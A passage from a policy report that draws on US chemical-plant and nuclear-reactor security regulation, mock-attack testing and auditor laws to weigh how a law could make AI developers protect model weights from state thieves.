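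The table closely resembles a list of required controls, which Congress had tried to prevent. A facility could still propose something different, but a manager who wanted quick approval had good reason to offer what DHS was looking for. Regulators who have to judge thousands of plans consistently will probably develop such a list even if the law doesn't provide one.

GAO's auditors watched two inspections. The inspectors read policies and network maps, interviewed staff and toured the control and server rooms. They did not try to break into the network or interact with it at all, because a test could disrupt the plant. They could ask staff to demonstrate a control, but the facility could offer documents instead if a demonstration would violate its own policies. DHS would therefore have known more about the imaginary chlorine company's access rules than about whether a hacker could bypass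 them.

DHS also had few people able to judge a difficult case. In July 2019 it had 136 inspectors and two expert cyber analysts. The most computer-dependent plants made up four per cent of facilities, or about 130 sites, so each analyst had to advise about 65 of them and also review the cyber sections of other facilities' plans.

### How the guidance aged

The instruction to deter cyber sabotage was as sound in 2020 as when DHS wrote it, but DHS had gone more than ten years without reviewing or updating the guidance that explained it to facilities. DHS had written in the guidance that it would probably revise the document periodically, but never set up a process for doing so.

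In 2014, DHS compared the guidance with a newer cybersecurity framework from NIST. It found no significant gaps but identified possible improvements, such as protection for removable storage devices. Programme officials told GAO that cloud computing was another reason to review the guidance. DHS had also written newer handbooks for its inspectors, but had not designed them to help facilities choose their defences.

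Two of the five trade associations GAO interviewed said the guidance was no longer as relevant to their larger members, whose own programmes met or exceeded it. Officials at one of them thought smaller companies still found it useful. Smaller companies were therefore the most likely to rely on the old guidance, and had the least expertise to notice what was missing.

DHS could have updated its guidance for chemical facilities without changing the standard, whereas HHS would have had to amend a binding regulation, the HIPAA Security Rule, to make encryption compulsory. A legislature that writes a broad standard for securing model weights should therefore set review dates for the guidance as well as for the law.

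GAO recorded that DHS approved a schedule of quarterly updates and longer reviews after the audit. When the programme ended, DHS was also planning a rule to strengthen the physical and cyber standards, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*.

### Costs and results

*CFATS Lapse Impacts* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2023), citing the agency's website, reports that inspectors were visiting about 160 sites a month by 2023. At that rate they could visit every high-risk facility within two years, so the programme was no longer stalled as it had been in its early years. The inspectors found unmonitored intrusion alarms, poor control of mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks.

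The administration's later budget proposal cut $40 million and 178 posts because the programme had ended and a related one was delayed, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). That gives a rough cost to the government of $12,500 for each of the 3,200 facilities. The figure excludes what the facilities themselves spent on guards, fences and software, which was the expense critics cared about.

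HSToday reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran CFATS, claimed the programme had improved security by nearly 60 per cent. That figure deserves caution because GAO found in 2018 that DHS's new performance measure did not capture how much less vulnerable a facility became once inspectors had verified its planned improvements. DHS had still not fixed this by April 2020.

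### Why the programme ended

Congress authorised CFATS only for limited periods. The first authorisation lasted three years, and later renewals included four years in 2014 and 15 months in 2019. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for another two years. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the bill in the Senate on 26 July, and the programme's authority lapsed two days later.

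Paul argued that the programme burdened businesses, kept small companies out of the market and duplicated other agencies' work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) partly supported the claim of duplication. It identified eight other federal programmes whose requirements or guidance generally matched at least half of the CFATS standards, but counted only about 550 of the 3,300 facilities, or 16 per cent, as definitely subject to another programme. This overlap was a reason to coordinate the rules for those sites, but a weak reason to abolish them everywhere else.

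He also argued that companies had protected their plants before the government got involved because they had to insure them, as ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) recounts. But insurance gives an owner more reason to protect an expensive plant than to prevent the theft of a few drums of chemicals that are cheap to replace but could kill people elsewhere. The same gap between private and public losses may lead AI developers to underspend on security.

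### What happened after July 2023

CISA could no longer make facilities report their chemicals, follow their security plans or admit its inspectors. It encouraged them to keep their security measures and offered voluntary help through its ChemLock programme, but a company could lawfully stop monitoring its fence.

Nobody knows how many did. GAO's September 2026 audit, *Chemical Security*, reports that CISA had not assessed the effects of the lapse. GAO considered analysing the old inspection records, but CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form. The end of the programme could have shown how much a security duty changes what companies do, but the government did not collect the evidence.

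The American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* reports that, in a January 2024 survey of the Council's members, 96 per cent supported restoring CFATS. Companies may have supported it because they valued the protection or because, as Paul argued, large firms benefit from rules that are harder for small ones to meet. The survey result is consistent with either explanation.

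The companies and officials GAO interviewed agreed that the greatest loss was the vetting of staff and visitors against the federal terrorist watchlist, which private companies can't search themselves. CISA had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. That seems cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, though being on the list doesn't prove that any of them was.

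CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, amid wider federal job cuts. CISA then stopped most on-site assessments under ChemLock, the voluntary substitute for CFATS. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary vetting, but DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. CFATS had still not been restored three years after it lapsed, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

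### Approving a plan for model weights

Mitch and colleagues outline a possible regime for AI developers that follows nearly the same steps, from registration and risk tiers to plan approval and inspection. It would be far easier to run for a few frontier developers than for 3,200 chemical sites, because officials could read every plan closely and inspect again whenever a developer built a new cluster. If the tiers depended on what a stolen model could do, officials would need to test the models or check the developer's results, because many chemical facilities misreported their own hazards.

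The shortage of experts would be harder to avoid. Every frontier developer would need a cyber analyst, as 4 per cent of chemical facilities did, and a generalist inspector with a handbook would be little use. A regulator should hire its specialists before the first plans arrive. The law should also set the regulator a deadline for each decision and make developers follow their proposed plans until it decides. Otherwise a backlog like the one in 2011 could leave a model with no binding protection for most of its useful life.

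I expect developers to ask for something like the 2006 ban on requiring particular measures. They would have a reasonable case, since officials can become attached to outdated technology.

However, Congress wrote that ban for sites as different as refineries and corner stores, whereas frontier developers are much more alike, so a weight-security law could let the regulator reject a plan that lacked a basic measure, such as two-person approval for copying the weights, unless the developer offered something equally strong. The law should also let officials tell a developer which measures would be enough.

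Approval can also help a regulator learn about weaknesses early. Chemical companies told GAO that they had discussed vulnerabilities candidly with their CISA contacts because they didn't fear punishment. A weight-security regulator would need similar candour, since developers know their own systems best. But with so few developers, the same officials would deal with the same security teams for years and might become reluctant to reject their plans.

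The loss of watchlist checks is a reason to keep government services legally separate from the security duty. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers access to government vetting of personnel even without mandatory standards. If Congress authorised that access separately, the vetting could continue after a security mandate expired. It would have to draw on records other than a terrorist watchlist, which would be unsuitable for finding an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

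An expiry date in a law on weights would force legislators to notice if freely available models caught up with closed ones and the duty lost most of its purpose. But CFATS expired two days after one senator objected to a bill to extend it, which almost the whole House had supported, and not because Congress had concluded that it was obsolete. Even a short gap in a law on weights could matter, because reviving the law would not recover weights stolen in the meantime. Instead of setting an expiry date, a legislature could require a formal review every few years and keep the duty in force unless it voted to repeal it.

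## The defined attacker in nuclear security regulation

DHS asked chemical facilities to plan for various kinds of attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, also tells operators how capable an attacker they must be able to stop. The NRC says its rules have included a description of that attacker, called the design basis threat, since 1979. The design basis threat is probably the closest precedent for a law requiring AI developers to withstand one of RAND's attacker classes.

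### The attacker in the rule

eCFR's *Purpose and scope* gives the public description, section 73.1 of the NRC's rules, as it stood in July 2026. The attackers have military training, are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to destroy. They may come in one group or several, through one entrance or many, on land or by water. They carry silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents. Someone inside the plant may pass them information, switch off alarms or join the fighting. The rule also lists an internal threat, truck and boat bombs, and a cyber attack.

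The public text describes attackers with automatic weapons but omits the figures that determine how hard it is to defend a plant against them, such as the number of attackers and the size of their bombs. Plants receive these details as Safeguards Information, the protected category described earlier. The part on computers, which is the most relevant to model weights, is also the shortest and consists of the words "a cyber attack".

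Reactor operators must protect against sabotage. Operators of two fuel plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, handle material such as highly enriched uranium and must also prevent its theft. The regulations define nearly the same attacker in both cases, but theft is closer to the problem AI developers face.

The NRC's five commissioners decide what goes into the description, after its threat assessment staff recommend changes.

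### From a description to a duty

Section 73.55 requires reactor operators to be able to detect intruders who fit this description, assess what they are doing, intercept them and neutralise them before they can cause significant damage to the reactor core or sabotage its spent fuel. Section 73.54 requires operators to protect important digital systems against cyber attacks up to the level of the design basis threat. Operators write plans for physical security, guard training, emergencies and cybersecurity, and the NRC reviews them.

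This is an outcome duty, but the NRC added many prescriptive rules to it. A reactor needs at least ten armed responders, cleared zones next to its barriers, a minimum level of lighting and a review of its security programme every 24 months. Guards need 40 hours of on-the-job training. An inspector can count guards at any time, but can check whether they would defeat an attack only by staging one.

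The prescriptive rules have become outdated faster than the outcome duty. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to rewrite much of this system, the NRC argues that modern sensors detect intruders better than a person watching under the required lighting, and that the cleared zones are no longer always necessary. A plant could replace its lights with better sensors without changing the description of the attacker.

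### How the attacker changed after September 2001

The NRC revised the design basis threat by order on 29 April 2003, 19 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congressional Research Service (2006) lists the revision's additions as they appeared in the NRC's later proposed rule. The NRC now assumed that attackers were willing to die and could work in several teams, enter from several directions, arrive by boat, and combine a vehicle bomb with another assault. It also made its assumptions about insiders more flexible.

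In 2005, Congress gave the NRC 12 factors to consider, including attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The final rule, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), followed in March 2007. The NRC could bind existing licence holders by order while it worked on the rule, so plants did not wait five and a half years for stronger requirements. A regulator of AI developers would need a similar power, since a model might be obsolete before an ordinary rulemaking ended.

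GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found that the NRC had revised the threat through a "generally logical and well-defined" process. The staff started from what terrorists had shown they could do. But the same staff also collected the nuclear industry's comments on their drafts, and then dropped some weapons that the industry had objected to. The report concluded that this created the appearance that the NRC had based changes on what the industry considered feasible to defend against rather than on the threat itself. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. The public can't check either account, because the details of the drafts and the intelligence are secret.

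GAO also criticised the commissioners for having no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat. It recommended that they adopt such criteria, and that a different office collect the industry's comments. Danielle Brian, who led the watchdog group POGO, told Congress that GAO's report was "shocking" and that it detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*), but GAO had described only an appearance of influence.

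Officials can reasonably consider what a private company can afford when they decide what it must do, but not when they describe the attacker. If they remove a weapon from the description because guards couldn't cope with it, the description no longer shows that terrorists may have that weapon, and nobody else is told to prepare for it.

### Air attacks and the Ninth Circuit

The 2007 rule left out attacks from the air, although Congress had included them among the 12 factors. The NRC reasoned that other parts of the federal government were responsible for stopping hijacked aircraft, and that it had separately ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions.

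The advocacy group Public Citizen and others challenged the rule in court. They argued that the NRC had based it on what private guards could reasonably handle instead of on what would adequately protect the public, as the law required. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule. It accepted that the NRC could rely on other agencies to prevent an attack from the air and on the plants to limit the damage. The court reviewed whether the NRC had acted reasonably, so its decision doesn't establish that plants are safe from aircraft.

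The decision gives a regulator considerable freedom to divide the work of defence between a company and the government. This division makes sense for attacks using airliners, because airport screeners and fighter pilots already defend against them. It would make less sense to assign part of the threat to an agency with no programme for dealing with it.

### Enemies of the United States

The NRC's rules contain a broader exclusion that predates the design basis threat. Under section 50.13, applicants for a reactor licence don't have to provide measures specifically to protect the plant against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (*Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted this rule in September 1967. According to the Congressional Research Service, people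 had feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida.

The Atomic Energy Commission argued that defending the country against foreign enemies was the job of the armed forces and the internal security agencies, and that no practical reactor design could withstand every modern weapon. It said officials in a licensing hearing would have to guess whether a particular country might attack a particular plant decades later, and the evidence would be extremely sensitive. It added that other important industrial sites faced the same danger, which the nation as a whole had to share. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

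The NRC repeated the exclusion in 2007 for a newer type of licence, in *Attacks and destructive acts*, and the rules it issued in 2026 for advanced reactors contain a section with the same title.

Taken literally, the words "or other person" in section 50.13 could excuse a plant from defending itself against al-Qaeda, which would defeat the purpose of the 2003 changes. The NRC explained in its 2007 rule that the section was mainly meant to relieve private companies of defending against attacks that only a foreign military could normally carry out. The design basis threat depends on what the attackers can do, whatever their nationality or sponsor. A plant must therefore stop a small team of commandos sent by a foreign government if the team is no more capable than the attackers described in the design basis threat, but it doesn't have to stop a missile.

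The same approach would help with model weights, because a developer under attack often can't tell who is responsible. If a law excused developers when the attacker was a foreign government, every theft would invite an argument about attribution. Defining the attacker by skills, budget and access would avoid that argument, and RAND's classes already largely do this.

But the reasons for excluding enemy states apply only partly to model weights. The points about practicality and secret evidence do apply, since SL5 may not yet be achievable and much of what is known about foreign intelligence services is classified.

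The case for relying on national defence is much weaker for model weights. A country that bombed an American reactor would expect a military response, so the armed forces protect the plant even with no soldiers nearby. A country that secretly copied a model might never be identified, and might face little punishment if it were. The armed forces also don't screen the traffic leaving a developer's data centre the way they monitor airspace. If Congress copied section 50.13 into a law on weights, nobody would be responsible for stopping the attackers who worry governments most unless Congress also gave a federal agency that job.

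American law sometimes requires private companies to prepare for attacks by states, as the Defense Department's Level 3 controls do. A legislature could require developers to withstand RAND's fourth class of attacker, states on routine operations, and make a named agency responsible for helping them defend against the fifth, states on top-priority operations. The agency could supply intelligence, staff vetting and tested hardware. Developers would still have to use that help, so a theft by a fifth-class attacker would not automatically excuse poor security.

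### Mock attacks

Since 1991, the NRC has tested the outcome duty with "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock adversary force tries to break into a working plant. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC inspected each plant about once every eight years before September 2001 and once every three years afterwards. In 2005, Congress made once every three years the legal minimum. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable, and the NRC must reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the result.

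The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how an inspection worked in 2025. Inspectors toured the site, studied the guards' positions and played out attacks on a model of the plant. They then designed scenarios around the weaknesses they had found, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers, using electronic equipment instead of live weapons, tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or spent fuel. A separate shift of guards protected the plant during the exercise.

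The inspectors judged each exercise by whether the plant carried out its defensive strategy effectively. They rated an exercise "marginal" if the attackers destroyed some but not all of the equipment they needed to destroy, and "indeterminate" if something artificial had distorted the result. In 2025 the NRC completed 33 exercises, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. It recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year.

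Plants did much worse in the early years. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants by 1998, and that 27 of them failed to stop the mock attackers from achieving a simulated meltdown, even though their owners had strengthened security in advance. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has campaigned for stronger plant security for decades.

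He estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year. The NRC counted eight failures in eight years. If it inspected about 18 sites a year throughout that period, as it did in 2025, the failure rate would be about 6 per cent, near the bottom of his range.

The improvement is some of the best evidence in any of these industries that a security duty changed what companies could actually do. The evidence is imperfect because the attackers, the scoring and the threat description all changed after 2001. Plants may also have become better at exercises in particular, since staff can prepare for a test they know is coming but would not know the date of a real attack.

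The exercises are also artificial in ways that can disadvantage the defenders. In NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff complain that simulations and pauses can skew a plant's performance. Some tactics, such as crawling through a narrow opening in a security boundary, are so hard to simulate fairly that staff planned to stop testing them.

Failing an exercise had mild consequences. The NRC rated every ineffective exercise since 2018 "green", its lowest grade, which means very low security significance. The plant had to fix the problem but faced no further action once it had. This may encourage operators to treat the exercises as a chance to learn. It also means that heavy penalties can't explain the plants' improvement.

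Nuclear plants appear to have more trouble with computer security than with physical security, even though their operators have a defined attacker to plan against, an approved plan and regular inspections. In 2025, inspectors recorded 61 security findings at nuclear plants, of which 41 concerned cybersecurity. Most findings were minor. The NRC began its baseline cybersecurity inspections only in 2022 and expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as operators gain experience.

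### The changes of 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations in May 2025, including changes to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in reactor security. In February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed letting plants write their own exercise scenarios, subject to NRC approval. The staff wanted to keep two exercises per inspection, because a single exercise might end quickly or test only one route of attack.

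The commissioners went further than their staff. Their April decision, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), kept one NRC-run exercise and one plant-run exercise for the current cycle and ended the NRC-run exercise after that.

| | In 2025 | Current cycle, to 2028 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises in each three-year cycle that the NRC runs or inspects | Two run by the NRC | One run by the NRC and one by the plant | One run by the plant, with the NRC observing |
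| Who writes the scenario for the NRC's exercise | The NRC | The NRC or the plant, with NRC approval | No NRC exercise |
| Result of a failed exercise | A green finding | No finding for the failure itself, but the plant must correct weaknesses | No decision yet on a different approach |

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that operators would make the exercises more realistic because they know their own plants best. He also said that labels such as "effective" and "ineffective" had made people care too much about winning. But operators also know which weaknesses would be expensive to fix. Lyman recalls that the industry proposed much the same arrangement before September 2001. David Orrik, who then led the NRC's testing team, dismissed it as a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

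Lyman calls the legal basis for the change dubious. The 2005 law requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" that include mock attacks. The NRC could argue that watching a plant's own exercise counts as conducting an evaluation. That reading is possible but strange, because the law also requires the NRC to guard against conflicts of interest.

Another change repeats the problem that GAO identified in 2006. The NRC planned to cap how many of the attacker's capabilities any one exercise can use. The industry would develop a scoring method for the cap, and NRC staff would evaluate it. Staff wanted scenarios that would be reasonable "for a private security force to defend against". The Department of Energy already has a similar scheme, and a joint government committee recommended adapting it, so the idea did not come only from the plants. But the design basis threat could stay the same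 on paper while the exercises tested less of it. Staff acknowledged that the cap might create that perception.

The NRC is also cutting routine security inspections from about 287 hours a year at each plant to between 149 and 170. Cybersecurity inspections will take place every three years instead of every two. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the new approach focuses on the issues most important to security. NRC staff warned that the longer gap between cyber inspections could delay finding weaknesses that operators had missed.

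In June 2026 the NRC proposed changing the underlying duties as well. The proposal would replace "high assurance" of protection with "reasonable assurance", which the commissioners have treated as equivalent since 2016. It would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and many other prescriptive rules, and cut tactical drills from four a year to two. With the commissioners' approval, a plant could rely entirely on the police or other outside forces for its armed response. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and work hours, would save the industry and the agency about $45 million to $52 million a year.

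The proposal would also let plants choose a new approach, under which they would have to prevent a release of radiation above a set dose, whether or not the core was damaged. UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that this would tolerate attacks that caused worse accidents than Three Mile Island in 1979, and that local police lack the training to replace a plant's guards. The NRC's best argument is that new reactors may be designed so that sabotage can't release much radiation, in which case a large guard force would be wasteful. That argument is much weaker for existing reactors, which the NRC says could comply by continuing to prevent core damage.

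### A defined attacker for model weights

The nuclear rules show that a description of an attacker can remain useful for decades as technology changes. They also show that regulators can weaken the duty without changing the description, by testing compliance less often, letting companies design the tests or redefining failure. A law on model weights would therefore need to protect the tests as carefully as the description. It could set a minimum frequency for tests, as Congress did for reactors, and require the regulator or an independent team to choose and carry out the test attacks.

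It should also separate two decisions that the NRC combined. Without consulting developers, intelligence agencies could describe what attackers can do. The regulator could then consult developers, decide which of those attackers a private company must withstand, and record which agency is responsible for the rest. Developers would still influence the regulator's decision, and should, because they know what the controls cost. But they could no longer get a threat removed from the government's assessment by objecting to the cost of stopping it.

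Part of the nuclear approach depends on protecting a fixed site, where fences, locked doors and long corridors give guards time to respond and an assault is hard to miss. Model weights may be stored in several data centres, some of which belong to other companies, and the developer would have to protect every copy, including those on machines that answer customers' requests. An intruder in the developer's network can also wait months before copying anything, so a mock attack would need to last much longer than one on a nuclear plant. A few successful defences would provide little evidence that the developer could stop the most capable states.

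The regulator's expertise would be another constraint. The NRC borrows special forces soldiers to plan its mock attacks and still uses outside contractors for cyber inspections. In April 2026 the commissioners asked staff to assess whether the agency could do those inspections itself by 2029. A regulator of AI developers would need military or intelligence hackers to help from the start, because nearly all its work would concern computers.

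The largest difference is that a reactor needs a licence to operate. The NRC can therefore reject a poor security plan before the reactor starts running, and can later order changes, suspend the licence or shut the plant down. No American law requires a licence to train or run an AI model, and the state frontier AI laws rely mainly on penalties of up to a few million dollars. A developer that failed a mock attack could keep its model running while it disputed the result.

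The strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues propose for AI developers would set goals for protection against states and give the regulator the power to suspend operations. This would be weaker than licensing, because the regulator would act after a developer had started work. The regulator could still stop a developer from moving its best model onto a system that had just failed a test. But it might hesitate to suspend a developer if hospitals and government departments relied on its model, so it would also need smaller sanctions, such as a ban on new copies of the weights until the developer had fixed the fault.

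## Checking protection against state attackers before a breach

A legislature could copy the nuclear approach and order AI developers to protect their weights from a defined state attacker. Mitch and colleagues give an example of such an outcome duty, under which developers must prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from gaining access to the weights, copying them or tampering with them. The regulator would have to decide whether each developer complied before any theft had occurred. It could review the design of the defences, send a team to attack them, or ask whether the developer had ever detected a theft. Each of these methods can show that a developer has failed, but it is much harder to show that one has succeeded.

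### Reviewing the design

Reviewers would probably compare a developer's defences with RAND's lists of measures for SL4 and SL5. This comparison works best for finding gaps. For example, a reviewer doesn't need secret information to notice that a company has no insider-threat programme.

A developer with every measure on the list is harder to judge. Competent reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same plan, because the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about defending against states. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over the details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a few tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

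For the estimates behind the lists, RAND's experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 kinds of attack, assuming the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences. The scores therefore don't show how likely the attacks are to succeed against a company at SL4. Eight of the 38 were probably feasible only for states, so a reviewer whose career had focused on criminal attackers might not think to ask about them.

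RAND's lists call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Showing that the layers are independent is harder than counting them. Suppose each of four layers has a one-in-three chance of failing against a state attacker. If the failures are unrelated, the attacker gets through all four about 1 per cent of the time. If all four layers rely on the same login system, the chance could be close to one in three.

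A points system like the defense department's would also be misleading here. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't compensate for a gap elsewhere. A developer could score well and still have its weights stolen from one forgotten copy.

Outsiders have had little beyond impressions to judge by. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This was an informed guess, since Thiergart co-leads a cross-industry group trying to make SL5 possible, but she noted that nobody had stated it publicly.

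### The arithmetic of a clean test

A regulator can learn more by having skilled people try to steal a harmless file that stands in for the weights. Suppose each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. At 95 per cent confidence, n failures rule out any value of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5 per cent likely. The highest success rate still possible is therefore:

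p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten tests without a breach, attackers' true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5 per cent at the same confidence level takes 59 tests without a breach.

| Tests without a breach | Highest success rate still possible | Time needed at eight months a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 8 months |
| 5 | 45% | 3 years |
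| 10 | 26% | 7 years |
| 20 | 14% | 13 years |
| 59 | 5% | 39 years |
| 299 | 1% | 199 years |

The eight-month figure comes from a real exercise that Mitch and colleagues describe, in which a CISA team imitated a state attacker against a federal agency. A regulator could shorten the wait by sending several teams at once, but their tests wouldn't really be independent. The developer would fix whatever one team found first, so the others would then be testing a different system, and teams with similar training would tend to miss the same flaws. The results would therefore be less certain than they appear in the table.

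Even with a 5 per cent success rate, a state that made ten independent attempts would have a 40 per cent chance of getting the weights at least once. RAND's fourth class includes countries that can run such operations more than 100 times a year, though presumably against many targets.

The figures also hold only if the testers are as good as the attacker. If a state would succeed twice as often as the test team, 59 clean tests rule out only success rates above about 10 per cent for the state. Nobody knows the real ratio. An attacker in RAND's fifth class has a thousand people and several years, whereas Mitch and colleagues found that commercial testers typically work for two or three months. If such a team fails, the developer may have shown only that it can stop a team of that size.

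By the same arithmetic, a regulator can detect bad security much more easily. If a team would succeed half the time, five tests have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one breach. Even a single successful theft is enough to show that security is inadequate, which is why the early mock attacks on nuclear plants were so informative.

Developers can also test individual defences far more often than the whole system. RAND's SL4 list includes automated attempts to copy the weights out. A developer could run hundreds of these a year, enough to show that its alarms catch nearly every method it has thought of.

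### Teams that imitate real attackers

Bank regulators already use long, realistic attacks to check computer defences. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. Specialists first study who would want to attack a particular bank and how those attackers behave. Accredited testers then use the same methods on the bank's live systems, and only a few employees know about the exercise. Afterwards the bank agrees a plan with its supervisors to fix what the testers found. The Bank of England publishes common findings, including basic faults such as weak passwords, without naming anyone.

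The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made this kind of test compulsory for financial firms that authorities select. Since January 2025, these firms have generally had to undergo one at least every three years, with an active attack phase of at least 12 weeks. The largest banks must use outside testers. A firm that finishes receives an attestation that it carried out the test properly, not that it could stop a state attacker.

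A three-year cycle would be too slow for AI developers, who may replace their best model several times in that period. Ten tests on that cycle would take about 30 years.

Commercial testers also lack classified knowledge of how states operate. Mitch and colleagues propose that CISA, the armed forces and the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, lend teams to developers. Some of these teams use secret intelligence to imitate particular countries, and they have experience testing isolated networks without damaging them. The military teams have worked with national laboratories on tests for AI systems since at least 2022. Defence contractors can already get such help free.

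But these teams are in short supply. They have trouble keeping staff, other parts of the government want their time, and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025. Developers may also hesitate to let government hackers into their networks, where they might see trade secrets or customers' data, and a bad result could bring more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the government team works openly alongside the developer's own defenders. These exercises would build trust and find flaws, but they wouldn't measure whether the developer could notice an unexpected attack.

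### Years without a detected theft

A developer's record of no detected thefts is evidence that its weights are safe only to the extent that the developer could detect a theft. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had gone undetected for a median of 11 days. But those cases include attacks by ransomware gangs, who reveal themselves when they demand payment.

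Spies stay in networks much longer. In *Another BRICKSTORM* (2025), Google's Threat Intelligence Group linked a spying campaign against American technology companies, law firms and others to China. The intruders stayed in victims' networks for 393 days on average, often longer than the victims kept the records that would have shown how they got in. In February 2024, American agencies said that another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

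These figures cover only intrusions that were eventually discovered. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Theft by insiders can also go unnoticed, even at a company with a strong reputation for security. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. According to American prosecutors, he started uploading files in May 2022, and Google discovered the uploads only around the end of 2023.

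A lack of detected thefts may be only weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20 per cent chance that a state stole a developer's weights last year, and that the developer would have detected 30 per cent of such thefts by now. If it has detected none, the chance that a theft occurred falls only to 15 per cent. If it would have detected 90 per cent of them, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

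A regulator should therefore find out how good a developer's monitoring is before relying on the developer's record. Testers could copy a dummy file and see how long the developer takes to notice. The regulator could also require developers to keep their logs for several years and to have outsiders search their networks for old intrusions. RAND recommends frequent searches of this kind from SL3 upwards.

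### Auditors in Illinois and California

The state frontier AI laws don't require developers to undergo mock attacks on their weights. Illinois comes closest to an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor examines compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, then writes a report that describes any failure to comply and makes recommendations. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

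Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls for compliance and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. An auditor could have that expertise without any experience dealing with foreign intelligence services.

The audit mostly tests whether a developer keeps its own promises. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights and how they use third parties to assess their safeguards against catastrophic risk. If a developer's framework promises a yearly test attack by hired hackers, the auditor can check that it happened, but if the framework mentions only "access controls", the auditor can confirm only that some exist. A developer that claimed it could withstand state attackers might face a harder audit, because the auditor could ask whether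 the claim was true, but a cautious developer would drop the claim.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That speed is a good reason not to write current security controls into a statute. But mandated transparency doesn't help an auditor decide whether a developer could stop a state attacker if the developer has never claimed that it could.

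California enacted two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored it, describes the framework as voluntary and says the organizations will have to show appropriate expertise. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters's summary of the bill says a state agency could investigate auditors and remove them from the registry.

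As described, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. An assessment of "systems and models" would also more naturally cover what a model does than who can copy it. But the registry could help later if California or another state required security tests and needed people to carry them out.

Someone would also have to check the auditors' work. Mitch and colleagues cite research which found that some of the scanning tools the payment card industry uses to verify security did not consistently detect known flaws. As a result, businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. With a developer's agreement, a regulator could plant a few harmless flaws in the developer's systems and see whether the auditor found them.

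### Attackers with better AI

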